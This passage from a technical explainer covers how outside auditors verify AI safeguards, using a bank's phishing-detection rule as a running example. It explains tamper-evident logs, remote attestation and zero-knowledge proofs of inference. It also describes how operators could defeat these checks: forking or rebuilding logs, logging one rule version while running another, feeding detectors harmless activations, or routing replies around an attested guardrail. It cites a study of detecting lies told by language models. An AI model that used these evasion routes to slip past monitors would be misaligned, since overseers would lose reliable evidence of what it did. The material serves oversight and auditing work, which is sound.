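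Sharif's draft usefully requires the software to label each record as written before, during or after the action. The software must record a decision to deny an action before the action would take place, since a later entry can't prove that a check was there to stop it. This requirement suits a blocked payment better than a phishing email, because the customer may already have read 200 tokens of the email by the time the rule fires.

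Repeating the full rule in every entry takes up space. *AgentLedger PoB* (Dembowski, 2026) instead puts a hash of the policy configuration in each signed entry, so nobody can substitute another policy later without invalidating the signature. The bank would then store the rule, its formula and its thresholds once, and would have to keep that copy safe because nobody can recover the text from the hash.

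### What a hash chain catches and what it misses

A hash function turns data of any length into a code of fixed length, and changing a single character produces a completely different code. The library uses SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same code. For event *e*ᵢ, it computes

*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

Each hash therefore depends on its own event and on every event before it. The first entry has no predecessor and uses the word "GENESIS" instead. Here are three entries from a bad morning at the bank, with invented hashes shortened from 64 characters to four:

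| Entry | Event | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00, engineer raises the phishing threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 | GENESIS | a31f |
| 2 | 11:30, customer reports a phishing email that the assistant wrote | a31f | b82e |
| 3 | 11:45, engineer restores the threshold to 0.5 | b82e | 09d4 |

Suppose the engineer later changes "0.9" in entry 1 to "0.6". The auditor's software recomputes the hash, gets 5c77 instead of a31f, and reports a mismatch. If the engineer also replaces a31f with 5c77 in entry 1, the check fails at entry 2, which still records a31f as the previous hash. Deleting entry 2 from the original log would also cause a mismatch, because entry 3 would then follow entry 1, whose hash is a31f, but still record b82e as the previous hash.

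The software must write the same event in the same way every time. The numbers 0.9 and 0.90 are equal but have different hashes, so a harmless change of format could look like tampering. Sharif therefore prescribes an exact format for each record, as do Bindschaedler and colleagues.

However, the engineer could delete entries 2 and 3 together. This would remove the customer's report and leave entry 1, which is a valid chain on its own. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain can confirm that nobody has truncated the trail, but this is true only if the auditor already has a later hash or knows how many entries to expect.

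The engineer could also change entry 1 and recompute all three hashes. SHA-256 is public and needs no secret key, so the new chain would pass every check. Making the chain longer would add little protection. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, writing and chaining one event took about 48 microseconds on an Apple computer. At that rate, someone could rebuild a chain of a million entries in under a minute.

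The same team tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The hash chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of the positions but missed both at the last entry. It exposed every swap of neighbouring entries but none of the ten forks. In a fork, two versions of a log share a beginning and then diverge. Each version is valid by itself, so the bank could show one to its regulator and the other to a customer's lawyer.

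### Moving the evidence out of the company's reach

The bank can cut off the tail of the chain, rebuild it or fork it undetected because it controls every copy of the latest hash. If it sends 09d4 to an outside auditor at noon, any later change to the three entries produces a different final hash, and a shortened chain no longer contains 09d4. The regulator and the lawyer can also compare what they received to detect a fork. Entries written after noon can still be changed undetected until the bank sends the next hash, so the interval between hashes limits how much anyone can rewrite.

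Bindschaedler and colleagues send one hash for each batch of 100 entries. They compute it with a Merkle tree, which hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash, the root, remains. To prove that an entry was in the batch, the bank shows the auditor that entry and the hashes needed to recompute the root. That takes seven hashes for 100 entries and 20 for a million, and the auditor sees none of the other entries. In the tampering tests, the tree also exposed changes to the last entry. But an attacker who can replace both the entries and the root can build a new tree.

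The team publishes its root hashes on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. It measured the work required for 100 transactions on a test network and projected a price of $2.30 for 100,000 events on a low-cost network, or $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. Bindschaedler and colleagues think using a blockchain is justified when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed beforehand on a neutral third party. A bank already has a regulator and an auditor, so depositing the hashes with them or with a timestamping service would probably be simpler. Someone also has to check that the hashes keep arriving, because the bank could delay one while it rewrites the latest entries.

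A digital signature lets anyone with the signer's public key check that the holder of the matching secret key signed exactly this text. If each reviewer signs with a personal key, a manager can't invent a reviewer's verdict. But if the bank signs the entries with its own key, it can rewrite the chain and sign it again. Nian and colleagues use a four-step scale of log integrity that runs from no protection up to signed entries, yet a hash held by an outsider may protect against tampering by the bank better than the bank's own signature.

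Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, combines these methods. A company that issues certificates submits each one to a log and gets back a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a set period. Anyone can search the logs for wrongly issued certificates. Under the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, anyone who has seen a timestamp can later demand proof that the log contains the certificate, and if none is provided, that is evidence that the log isn't working correctly. Merkle trees also make it efficient to prove that today's log contains everything in yesterday's.

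A public log for safeguards could contain only hashes of entries, to keep customers' conversations private. It would be harder to make the bank submit every hash. Certificate issuers have a strong reason to log each certificate, because the main browsers reject those that lack timestamps from a log. The bank lacks that incentive, since a refusal to help with phishing works just as well without a timestamp. It could create a similar one by programming its server to withhold every reply until the log had returned a receipt, but an outsider would then need evidence that the server ran that program.

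### Entries that nobody wrote

Zhao proves that hashes and signatures can't make up for missing entries. The proof compares two possible months at a bank. In the first, every phishing request ended in a refusal. The second was identical except that one phishing email got through and the bank never logged it. The bank's records are the same for both months, so any method that uses only those records must give the same result for both and can't establish that the safeguard worked every time. Zhao also cites an experiment in which an agent's own hash-chained log exposed none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the agent's software exposed all 28.

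Log records can go missing by accident. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) describes forwarding software that lost some records whenever it restarted. The simplest protection is a counter that numbers every conversation before it reaches the detector, so that a gap in the numbers shows a record is missing. But a counter can't reveal conversations that bypass it. It also can't reveal records lost at the end of the sequence unless someone knows the last number.

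Without a reliable counter, an auditor can still use two incomplete logs to estimate how many refusals both missed. Suppose the detector's log contains 900 refusals and the web server's log contains 800, of which 720 appear in both. The detector's log contains 720 of the server's 800, or 90%. If it also contains 90% of all refusals, there were 900/0.9 = 1,000 in total. The two logs together contain 980 different refusals, so about 20 are in neither. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations.

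Theodoro tested a more elaborate version that combined two kinds of activity log with a record of what the agents' actions had left behind. The estimated range contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 usable runs, or 269 of 300 if the discarded runs count as failures. Without that record, the range contained the true number in only 10 of the 277.

The estimate also depends on how the logs fail. If a crash deletes the same refusals from both of the bank's logs, the remaining entries match well and the estimate comes out too low. In one simulation, Theodoro made losses a fifth more common among actions that left no trace in the record of results. The range then contained the true number only 19% of the time, but it was barely wider than before, so the problem couldn't be seen in the output. An auditor has to find out which machines the logs share before trusting the estimate.

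### What to keep about conversations that raised no alarm

Even a complete log of triggers omits the violations that the detector missed, so the bank must also keep some record of the conversations that raised no alarm. A small random sample of these is weak evidence of how many violations were missed. In the bank's invented month, at the lower false positive rate, 99,205 conversations raised no alarm, and five of those were phishing. A reviewer who read 1,000 of them at random would probably find none. But that result would also be consistent with phishing in about 0.3% of them, or some 300 missed requests. Since the rule caught 95, the reviewer could conclude only that its true positive rate could be as low as 24%.

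The bank can improve its odds of finding missed requests by saving the highest score that each of GAVEL's 23 concepts reached in every conversation. Reviewers could then start with the near misses, such as a conversation with 0.95 for "create content" and 0.45 for "click/enter". If four of the five missed requests were among the 500 nearest misses, reviewers would find all four by reading those 500. They would still need a random sample to find phishing that the detector gives very low scores.

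An auditor could also use these peak scores to calculate which of the conversations that raised no alarm would have triggered the rule at a threshold of 0.4 instead of 0.5, or under a different formula, without running the model again. This works when the window covers the whole conversation and the rule contains no "not", because the rule then fires exactly when the peaks satisfy its formula. Rules with "not" also depend on the order in which concepts appeared, so peaks alone aren't enough for them.

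Peaks take up almost no space. The estimates below assume 2,000 tokens per conversation and two bytes for each score or activation value. They use the activations that GAVEL's detector reads from Mistral-7B, which are 4,096 numbers at each of 14 layers. The figure for a log entry is the one Bindschaedler and colleagues measured.

| What the bank keeps | Per conversation | For 100,100 conversations |
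|---|---|---|
| Peak score of each concept | 46 bytes | 5 MB |
| One tamper-evident log entry | 512 bytes | 51 MB |
| Full text | About 10 KB | 1 GB |
| Activations at every token | About 230 MB | 23 TB |

A plain log entry took 272 bytes in the same tests. Most of the increase to 512 bytes came from the more detailed fields. The hash chain and Merkle tree added only 36 bytes, so storage space is a poor reason to leave a log unprotected. An entry with the full rule text would be larger, but still small compared with the conversation.

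Storing activations is rarely worthwhile, because the bank can recompute them from the text if it has kept the exact model, although rounding differences could move a score very close to the threshold across it. Privacy is the stricter limit on keeping text, since nearly all of these customers did nothing wrong. The auditor should choose the sample, whatever its size, or at least set the sampling method before the month begins, so that the bank can't pick the conversations that make its safeguard look good.

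Larger companies will probably find it harder to read the log than to store it. Ojewale and colleagues expect millions of records and call for software that summarises them and picks out anomalies. The bank would have to log changes to that software too, because a filter that hides an alarm from reviewers has much the same effect as a detector that fails to raise it.

### Signed pointers between companies

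The bank's log covers only part of the system, because another company supplies the model. That company may refuse to share its raw logs, which contain trade secrets and other customers' data. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the company publish signed pointers instead. Each pointer gives the log's location and ID, the event's ID, and a few harmless details such as the model version.

For example, the provider might update the model on 1 March and record the safety tests in its own log. The bank's entry for the change would then include the provider's pointer to that record. In a dispute, an auditor bound to secrecy could ask the provider to open that one record. The bank should insist that the pointer include the record's hash, since the provider could otherwise rewrite the record and keep the same ID.

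Pointers matter even more for rules over activations, because only the company that runs the model can read the activations. If the provider runs the model, the detector is on the provider's machines and the full trigger entry is in the provider's log. The bank might hold only a pointer. If the provider then lost the entry, the bank could prove that the entry had existed but not which concepts had triggered the rule.

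Signed messages can also settle disputes about who did what. *AUDITA* (2026) traces this idea to PeerReview, a system in which computers sign all their messages and keep them in tamper-evident logs that witnesses check. The witnesses can tie any fault they detect to the computer responsible, and a computer that behaved correctly can always disprove a false accusation. If the provider signed each reply together with the model version, it couldn't later deny having sent a phishing email that it should have blocked. When a task passes through several companies or agents, each step must be connected to the one before it. Bindschaedler and colleagues record the hash of the request that led to each delegated task, and the IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), another draft, describes records for reconstructing the full chain from a user's intention to the action.

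### Sequence and cause

Ojewale and colleagues caution that a trail shows the order of events but not their causes. In the three-entry example, the engineer raised the threshold at 09:00 and a customer reported a phishing email at 11:30. The email might have got through at the old threshold too, so the trail doesn't establish that the engineer's change was responsible.

The investigator can answer that question from the concept scores. If "create content" peaked at 0.95 and "click/enter" at 0.62, the rule would have fired at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9, so the change did let the email through. If "click/enter" and the other two alternatives all peaked below 0.5, the detector would have missed the email at either threshold. The scores don't show why the engineer raised the threshold, or whether a manager had asked for fewer complaints about refusals, so the investigator has to talk to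 them to find out.

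## Proving that the declared safeguard was running

If an outsider holds the latest hash, the bank can't rewrite its log undetected, but it could have written false entries from the start. It could publish version 3 of its phishing rule, run version 2 because it annoys fewer customers, and have the server write "version 3" in every entry. The hash chain would still pass every check, and inspecting the server later wouldn't reveal which version it had been running.

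Two techniques produce evidence while the system runs. In one, hardware signs a statement identifying the program it loaded. In the other, the company supplies a mathematical proof that a reply came from a particular computation.

### How remote attestation works

A trusted execution environment is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine. Even an administrator can't read or change what runs inside. Each isolated area is an enclave, and remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check which program an enclave has loaded. Suppose the bank puts its phishing safeguard in a program that handles every message and reply. The procedure that Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe would then have four steps:

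1. The hardware hashes the program as it loads. The result, *m*, is the measurement.
2. The program takes the customer's message *x* and the reply *r*, and computes *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*).
3. The hardware signs *m* and *d* together with a key that the bank can't extract.
4. The auditor checks the signature against the hardware vendor's certificate, compares *m* with a hash of the published program, and recomputes *d* from the message and reply.

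*m* no longer matches if the bank changes even one line of the program, and neither does *d* if the bank changes the reply afterwards. The bank can't sign a corrected value of *d*. The hardware attests only to the program, but the auditor can trust *d* because the published code shows that the program hashes the actual message and reply.

An attestation also has to be fresh, or the bank could reuse one from before it switched the rule off. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes preventing this kind of reuse by having the person checking send a random number, which the hardware includes in what it signs.

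Bicakci's example is a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. The agency keeps its scoring criteria secret from applicants, who might otherwise write their proposals to suit the model. When it adopts the policy, it deposits a reference manifest, which is a signed list of approved hashes, in a public log. The hardware measures the model, the criteria and the prompt template, and an auditor compares the result with the manifest. The bank's manifest could list the hashes of its rule, thresholds, detector and model, so the bank could prove that it ran the approved rule without having to publish it. Bicakci would rather have a regulator or another independent body keep the manifest, because an agency that maintains its own has a conflict of interest.

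### A chatbot with an attested guardrail

Jin and colleagues built their system for people who use a chatbot run by a stranger and have only the stranger's claim that it has a guardrail. They used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and chat on Telegram, with GPT-5.1 as its language model. The agent ran in an Amazon Nitro Enclave and could reach a language model only through a small server that applied the guardrail to every input, tool call and reply. The developer's prompts stayed private because the agent was loaded after the enclave's measurement.

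To test verification, the team modified the guardrail's code in ten trials, the attestation document in 100 and the reply in 100. Verification failed every time, as it should have. This shows that the team combined the hashes and signatures correctly, but in these tests it did not try to break into the enclave or disable the guardrail from inside.

The enclave made each task between 25% and 38% slower on average:

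| Task | Ordinary server | Enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check with Llama Guard 3 | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Reply to a message from the safety test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Fact check with Loki, a tool that searches the web | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Reply to a factual question | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Each attestation took another 0.1 seconds to generate and 0.005 seconds to check. The enclave has to hold a small operating system and all the guardrail's software in memory, so the team needed a machine that cost $0.192 an hour. That is 18.5 times the $0.0104 an hour for an ordinary machine able to run OpenClaw, but it still comes to only about $140 a month, a small expense for a bank.

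A valid attestation proves that the guardrail ran, but the reply can still be unsafe. Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe cases on the safety test, and 41% of its flags were wrong. Attestations for the cases it missed would have been just as valid. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety. They add that a dishonest developer could study the open-source guardrail, design an agent whose misleading financial advice gets past it, and show customers a genuine attestation with the advice.

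In the team's Telegram demonstration, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new crypto token and asks the bot to attest its answer. The attestation in that version commits to the reply but not to the question, so someone could present the bot's "No" as the answer to a different question. The bot also attests its answers only when a user asks or when it decides to. A dishonest developer could therefore send requests for proof to the enclave and answer everything else from an unguarded server.

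Attaching an attestation to every reply would expose replies that skipped the safeguard to users who check. But it wouldn't protect the bank against phishing, because a customer who wants a phishing email won't complain that the attestation is missing. An auditor would have to compare the number of attestations with an independent count of replies, or the bank would have to make it impossible for an unguarded reply to leave the server. Anthropic has mentioned the related idea, for its own systems, of requiring a safety classifier's signature before the model can run.

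### Testing a model without seeing it

An auditor might want to test the bank's detector on phishing messages kept secret from the bank, which could otherwise train the detector on them. The bank also wants to keep its weights secret from the auditor. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes that both sides send their files to an enclave. The enclave generates an encryption key and attests to it, so each side knows that only the agreed program can open its files. The program runs the tests and releases one overall result, along with an attestation that binds the result to hashes of the model, test code and test data. When customers later use the model in another enclave, they can receive attestations that link each reply to the audited model and its score.

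The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to four bits per weight, in a Nitro Enclave. The team tested it on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarisation and toxicity. They compared it with the same compressed model outside an enclave and with a less compressed version on a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that usually runs language models.

| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU |
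|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| General-knowledge questions answered correctly | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

By the costs in the table, the enclave was about 48 times as expensive as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues give the ratio as 21.7, but that figure fits the ordinary processor without an enclave. Most of the difference comes from not using a GPU. 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the enclave and about eight minutes on the GPU. The team expects GPUs with protected modes to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

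Schnabl and colleagues let a company deploy the full model while the enclave tests a compressed copy. An attestation proves that the copy came from the full model, but not that the two behave alike. Any difference could be especially important for probes, because Shire and Kim found that a probe's false alarms can rise sharply when the model changes.

Releasing only an overall score also limits what the auditor can learn. A detector that misses 5% of phishing messages might miss every message of one kind. The test program could return the missed messages only to the auditor, who already knows what they say.

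### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a reply came from a particular model without relying on trusted hardware. The company first publishes a commitment to its model, a code that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each reply, it produces a proof that running the committed model on the prompt gives that reply. Anyone can check the proof without learning anything about the weights.

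Checking a computation can take far less work than repeating it. Language models spend much of their time multiplying large grids of numbers. Suppose a server claims that multiplying grids *A* and *B*, each with *n* rows and *n* columns, gives *C*. Repeating this in the ordinary way takes *n*³ multiplications. Instead, the checker can pick a random list of numbers *r* and test whether

*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

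This takes 3*n*² multiplications. With 4,096 rows and columns, that is about 50 million instead of 69 billion. If any number in *C* is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ, as long as the server had to commit to *C* before it learned *r*. Proof systems use more elaborate random tests that also cover the model's other steps and let the checker work from commitments instead of the grids. Random masking keeps the server's answers from revealing the weights.

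Generating the proof takes much more computation than checking it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an earlier system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with seven billion weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that systems of that generation could handle models with up to 13 billion weights.

Two systems described in November 2026 handle much larger models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, and Solberg's own system is called Sable.

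| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of them used for each token | Qwen2.5-32B, with 32 billion weights, all used for each token |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proving speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
| Time to check one proof | About 17 seconds | About 19 seconds |
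| Size of one proof | About 19 MB | About 141 MB |
| Overhead compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The FlashProve overhead comes from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). The two overheads aren't directly comparable because they are measured against different serving software. Sable's check time and proof size are for 4,096 tokens.

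Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. At that price, proving all 100,100 of the bank's monthly conversations would cost about $6,400 and occupy about four GPUs. However, the bank's weights are private because it trained its model further on customer-service transcripts, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs like Sable's would reveal private weights. The bank would produce that many in six days. It could instead prove a small sample for an auditor bound to secrecy, or use a system that hides the weights.

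FlashProve hides them, but by default a proof checks only one token. An optional setting checks every token by a looser standard. Solberg also notes that a reply cut short passes as a shorter reply. If the phishing rule stopped an email at token 214, a proof of the first 214 tokens would not show whether the rule or a failed connection had stopped it. Sable covers the whole reply and the rule for ending it.

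Both systems prove the computations of an integer version of the model, because the usual floating-point arithmetic gives slightly different results on different hardware. The integer version's most likely next token differed from the original model's at 13.7% of positions for Sable, and at 6.8% and 9.4% for FlashProve on two sets of text. A bank would have to serve customers the integer version, because it could not produce valid proofs for some replies honestly generated by the original.

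Other systems save work by proving only a random sample of the computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes proofs of this kind for a model with 70 billion weights, though the result comes from a single run. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) checks samples of the decimal arithmetic that the provider actually uses. With the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. The check may be enough to catch a provider that secretly uses a cheaper model, but it could miss a single changed link that turns a harmless email into phishing.

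These are recent research systems. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, quotes a description of FlashProve as "intermediate progress". The FlashProve team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol works. But Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code all match.

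### What remains outside the proof

A proof that a model produced a reply doesn't show that a safeguard checked it. Song's system doesn't cover separate classifiers unless the provider commits to them too. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) similarly note that, for agents, existing zero-knowledge systems prove one run of a model but not the rest of the process, including the results that tools return. A bank that wanted to prove that its whole safeguard ran would also need proofs for the detector, the rule and the action.

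Attestation can cover ordinary code more easily, but it leaves a gap when that code relies on an external service. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, Llama Guard ran on an outside service, so the attestation covered the code that requested a verdict but not the weights that produced it. The enclave's code could have verified that it had reached the real service, but not that the service was running Llama Guard rather than a cheaper model.

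The measurement also doesn't cover anything loaded after it is taken. If the developer's agent can run commands inside the enclave, it might disable the guardrail without changing *m*. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting prompts from the developer but not executable code. Similarly, if the bank's program reads the phishing threshold from a settings file after it starts, an engineer could raise the threshold and every attestation would still pass. The bank has to include the threshold in the measured program or have the program add the file's hash to the data that the hardware signs.

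The detector might also receive different text from what the customer typed. For example, an earlier step might shorten a long conversation and remove the harmful part. Bicakci handles this by recording one hash of the original application and another of the cleaned-up text sent to the model. An auditor can then check that the cleaning followed the agency's policy.

Attestation also depends on the hardware vendor. Song argues that it moves trust to the vendor's keys, its low-level software and the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. For Nitro Enclaves, Amazon both runs the cloud and vouches for the measurements. Its attestation is reasonable evidence of what a bank is running on rented Amazon machines, but it would be much weaker evidence about Amazon's own model. Schnabl and colleagues cite several successful attacks on other companies' enclaves.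 They note that an auditor could accept attestations from several vendors' hardware, but a flaw in any one of them could then leak the weights or test data.

Neither technique can fix a bad rule. If the bank adopted GAVEL's phishing formula, an enclave would still attest to it, even though the formula doesn't match the readable rule.

### When the safeguard reads activations

Proof-of-Guardrail could leave the language model outside the enclave because its guardrails read text. A rule like GAVEL's reads activations, which the model's operator would have to supply if the model ran outside the enclave. The operator could send activations from a harmless conversation, and the attested detector would correctly report that it had found no phishing in them.

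The model therefore has to run inside the protected environment too. At the speed of Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, the model would take almost two minutes to write the 214 tokens it produces before the phishing rule stops it. A bank would need GPUs with a protected mode, such as Nvidia's H100, and Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that a protected model couldn't yet span several GPUs. Compressing the model to fit on one GPU would change its activations, so the bank would have to retest its thresholds and perhaps retrain the detector.

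If the bank gets its model from an outside provider, only the provider can attest to the activations. The provider would have to run the bank's detector and rule inside its own enclave, or attest to the activations it sends to the bank. Both companies would need to agree on the model version. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report published by FAR.AI, proving which version is running is feasible with current methods and commercially useful.

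Zero-knowledge proofs could suit probes better, because a proof of the model's computation already covers its activations. A simple probe adds a few thousand multiplications per token, so extending the proof to the probe's score should take little extra computation. But the score would come from the integer version of the model, so the bank would have to set its thresholds using that version.

An auditor who can obtain the weights could more simply check stored fingerprints of the model's activations. *TOPLOC* describes a way to store these fingerprints in 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In its tests, they exposed every change to the model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm. The bank could save the fingerprints with each conversation and deposit their hashes with the auditor. The auditor could later pick 1,000 conversations, recompute the activations, check them against the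 fingerprints, and run the approved detector to see whether its scores match the log. The auditor would also have to compare the scores with the replies that customers received, because a match with the log would not show that the bank's server acted on the scores at the time.

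## What outside auditors need and how they test rules and triggers

Suppose the bank hires an outside auditor to check its phishing rule for the month of March. An attestation and a protected log help establish which software ran and what it recorded. The auditor still has to find out whether the rule made sense, whether it caught phishing, and what the bank's staff did about the alarms.

### An audit of the phishing rule

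The auditor reads before testing, because reading takes little effort and helps in choosing what to test. The auditor asks for the approved rule, the formula, the definition of each concept and the settings in force throughout March. Comparing the approved rule with the formula would reveal the mismatch over "grant", and the auditor could also see from the formula that a harmless conversation involving a customer's CV is worth testing.

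The auditor next compares the log with the history of the bank's settings. If the bank has kept the peak score of each concept for every conversation, a short program can apply the formula to all 100,100 conversations and list those where the result differs from the log. This can expose changes that nobody wrote down. For example, if the history gives a threshold of 0.5 for the whole month, but from 12 to 14 March the rule fired only when the scores were above 0.9, somebody probably raised the threshold for those three days.

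A gap in the triggers can also show that a detector was off. At the lower of GAVEL's two false positive rates, the phishing rule would fire about 29 times a day, so a day without triggers almost certainly means that the detector wasn't running. If a rule normally fires only twice a month, most days have no triggers, and the auditor can't tell from the rule's log whether it was running on those days.

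A log of triggers also won't show a gap if a safeguard has never covered part of the traffic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic first deployed models with blocking classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025, but the classifiers did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026. A complete and unaltered log could have looked normal throughout that period. To find missed traffic at the bank, the auditor needs a list of every route to the model, including those for employees and contractors, and has to send a test message along each one.

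The auditor then replays cases with known answers: phishing emails that customers reported, violations that reviewers confirmed and false alarms that reviewers dismissed. Each case should give the logged result when replayed on the versions in force at the time. Replaying the cases on the current versions also shows whether the bank's repairs worked. But the bank knows these cases and may have adjusted the rule until it passed them.

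The auditor also writes new tests. A seeded violation is a deliberate breach of the rule, sent through an ordinary customer account that the bank's staff don't recognise as the auditor's. Each violation should be paired with a near miss, a similar request that the rule allows. For example, a request for an email urging people to click on a link and confirm their password could be paired with a request for a notice warning customers never to click on such links. For every violation, the auditor checks whether the rule fired, whether the refusal arrived in time, whether an entry appeared in the log, and whether a reviewer looked at it. One senior person at the bank has to know about the exercise, because otherwise the fraud team might report the auditor to the police.

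The auditor also reads a mix of real conversations that the rule flagged and ones it didn't, without knowing which are which. If the rule flagged 895 conversations in the month and 95 of them were phishing, a random sample of 200 flagged conversations would contain about 21 phishing cases. The auditor could then estimate that roughly 7% to 15% of the rule's flags were correct.

Interviews cover what the records leave out. Engineers know who can change a threshold without approval, and reviewers know which alarms they have learned to ignore. Auditors need to check their answers against the log. If a reviewer says they read every conversation carefully but the log shows 60 verdicts in ten minutes, the auditor needs to ask about the discrepancy.

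### Why random samples miss rare failures

Suppose the auditor reads 3,000 random conversations that the rule did not flag and finds no phishing. If a share *p* of all unflagged conversations were missed violations, the chance of finding none in the sample would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.001. At 95% confidence, the share could therefore still be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 missed violations per million unflagged conversations. For any sample of *n* conversations with no violations, this upper limit is approximately 3/*n*.

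| Unflagged conversations read, with no misses found | Highest miss rate still plausible | Missed violations per million |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

That is a weak result when violations are rare. In the earlier example of a million conversations, a clean sample of 3,000 couldn't exclude a true positive rate below 9%. Larger samples quickly become impractical to read. At two minutes per conversation, 3,000 conversations take 100 hours, and 300,000 take one person about five years of full-time work.

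Seeded violations are far more efficient because each one tests whether the rule catches phishing, whereas almost every conversation in a random sample is harmless. If the rule catches all 300 of the auditor's phishing requests, the same calculation gives a true positive rate of at least 99% for requests of that kind. If it catches 285, the rate is probably between 92% and 97%.

The result holds only for "requests of that kind". Google's probe missed many more attacks once a language model had rewritten them as part of a story, so a test using only plainly worded requests would have overstated how many attacks the probe catches. The auditor should spread the requests over several styles and report each style separately, although this makes each estimate less precise. With 50 requests in one style, catching all of them supports a catch rate of only about 94% or more for that style. The random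 sample is still worth reading because it may contain a common kind of phishing that nobody thought to seed.

### Access, data and computing power

The auditor also has to decide what to ask the bank for. Companies often resist showing a model's internals because of trade secrets and privacy, but an auditor might do as well with more test messages. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured when more test messages can make up for not seeing the internals.

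A small neural network simulated the auditor and was trained many times with different amounts of access, data and compute. Access ranged from the audited model's final answer, through its numerical scores, to the activations in its hidden layers. Data was measured by the number of queries or transcripts, and compute by the size of the auditor's network. Comparing combinations that gave equally good results showed how much of one resource could replace another. A better method might achieve more with the same resources, so the results are a lower limit on what an auditor could do.

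In the first task, the simulated auditor estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries and a larger network helped most, while access to the model's internals usually added little. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, and the main difficulty is collecting enough of them.

The second task was to detect falsified answers. The developer replied to the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to change the answer while still looking plausible. An auditor who saw only the prediction did no better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries or the size of its network. On average, seeing the numerical score raised the AUC by 0.08, and seeing the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first hidden layer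 added 0.05, probably because it retains information about the input that later layers lose. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data made little difference.

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues tried to distinguish lies from honest replies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters.

| What the simulated auditor had | Average AUC for detecting lies |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
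| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

Each further layer added 0.01 or less. These are averages, and results differed widely between models. From the text alone, the AUC was 0.78 for Mistral's model and 0.91 for Google's Gemma, and for Mistral's model extra transcripts could make up for the missing layers. An access rule based on one model might therefore require too much or too little access for another.

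All the lies used in training came from models instructed to deceive. With full access and the most data, the AUC averaged 0.99 on new examples of the same kind but only 0.67 on other kinds, such as a model denying that it knows an answer after the user has revealed a harmful purpose. For one kind, two models' results were close to chance. Adding transcripts of the original kind usually slightly worsened results on other kinds, perhaps because the network learned details specific to the lies it had seen.

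Some of these results should carry over to the bank. The share of seeded phishing requests that the rule catches is an average over outputs, like the gap between two groups. The auditor can measure it from outside, and testing more messages will probably help more than looking at the activations. Checking whether the bank sent its detector the right activations is closer to the second task, and the results suggest that a mismatch might be detectable in the layers nearest the input.

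The fall from 0.99 to 0.67 is a reason to distrust any detector tested only on examples that resemble its training set, including GAVEL's "threaten" detector, which was trained on texts by a single language model. The number itself doesn't apply to "threaten", because the study was about lies rather than threats and tested a simulated auditor's network, not a deployed safeguard. Its first two tasks also used tiny classifiers with five numbers as input. Goyal and colleagues did not vary access to logs, settings or internal documents, which matter most in an audit of rules, although they say their framework could include them.

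### Levels of assurance and independence

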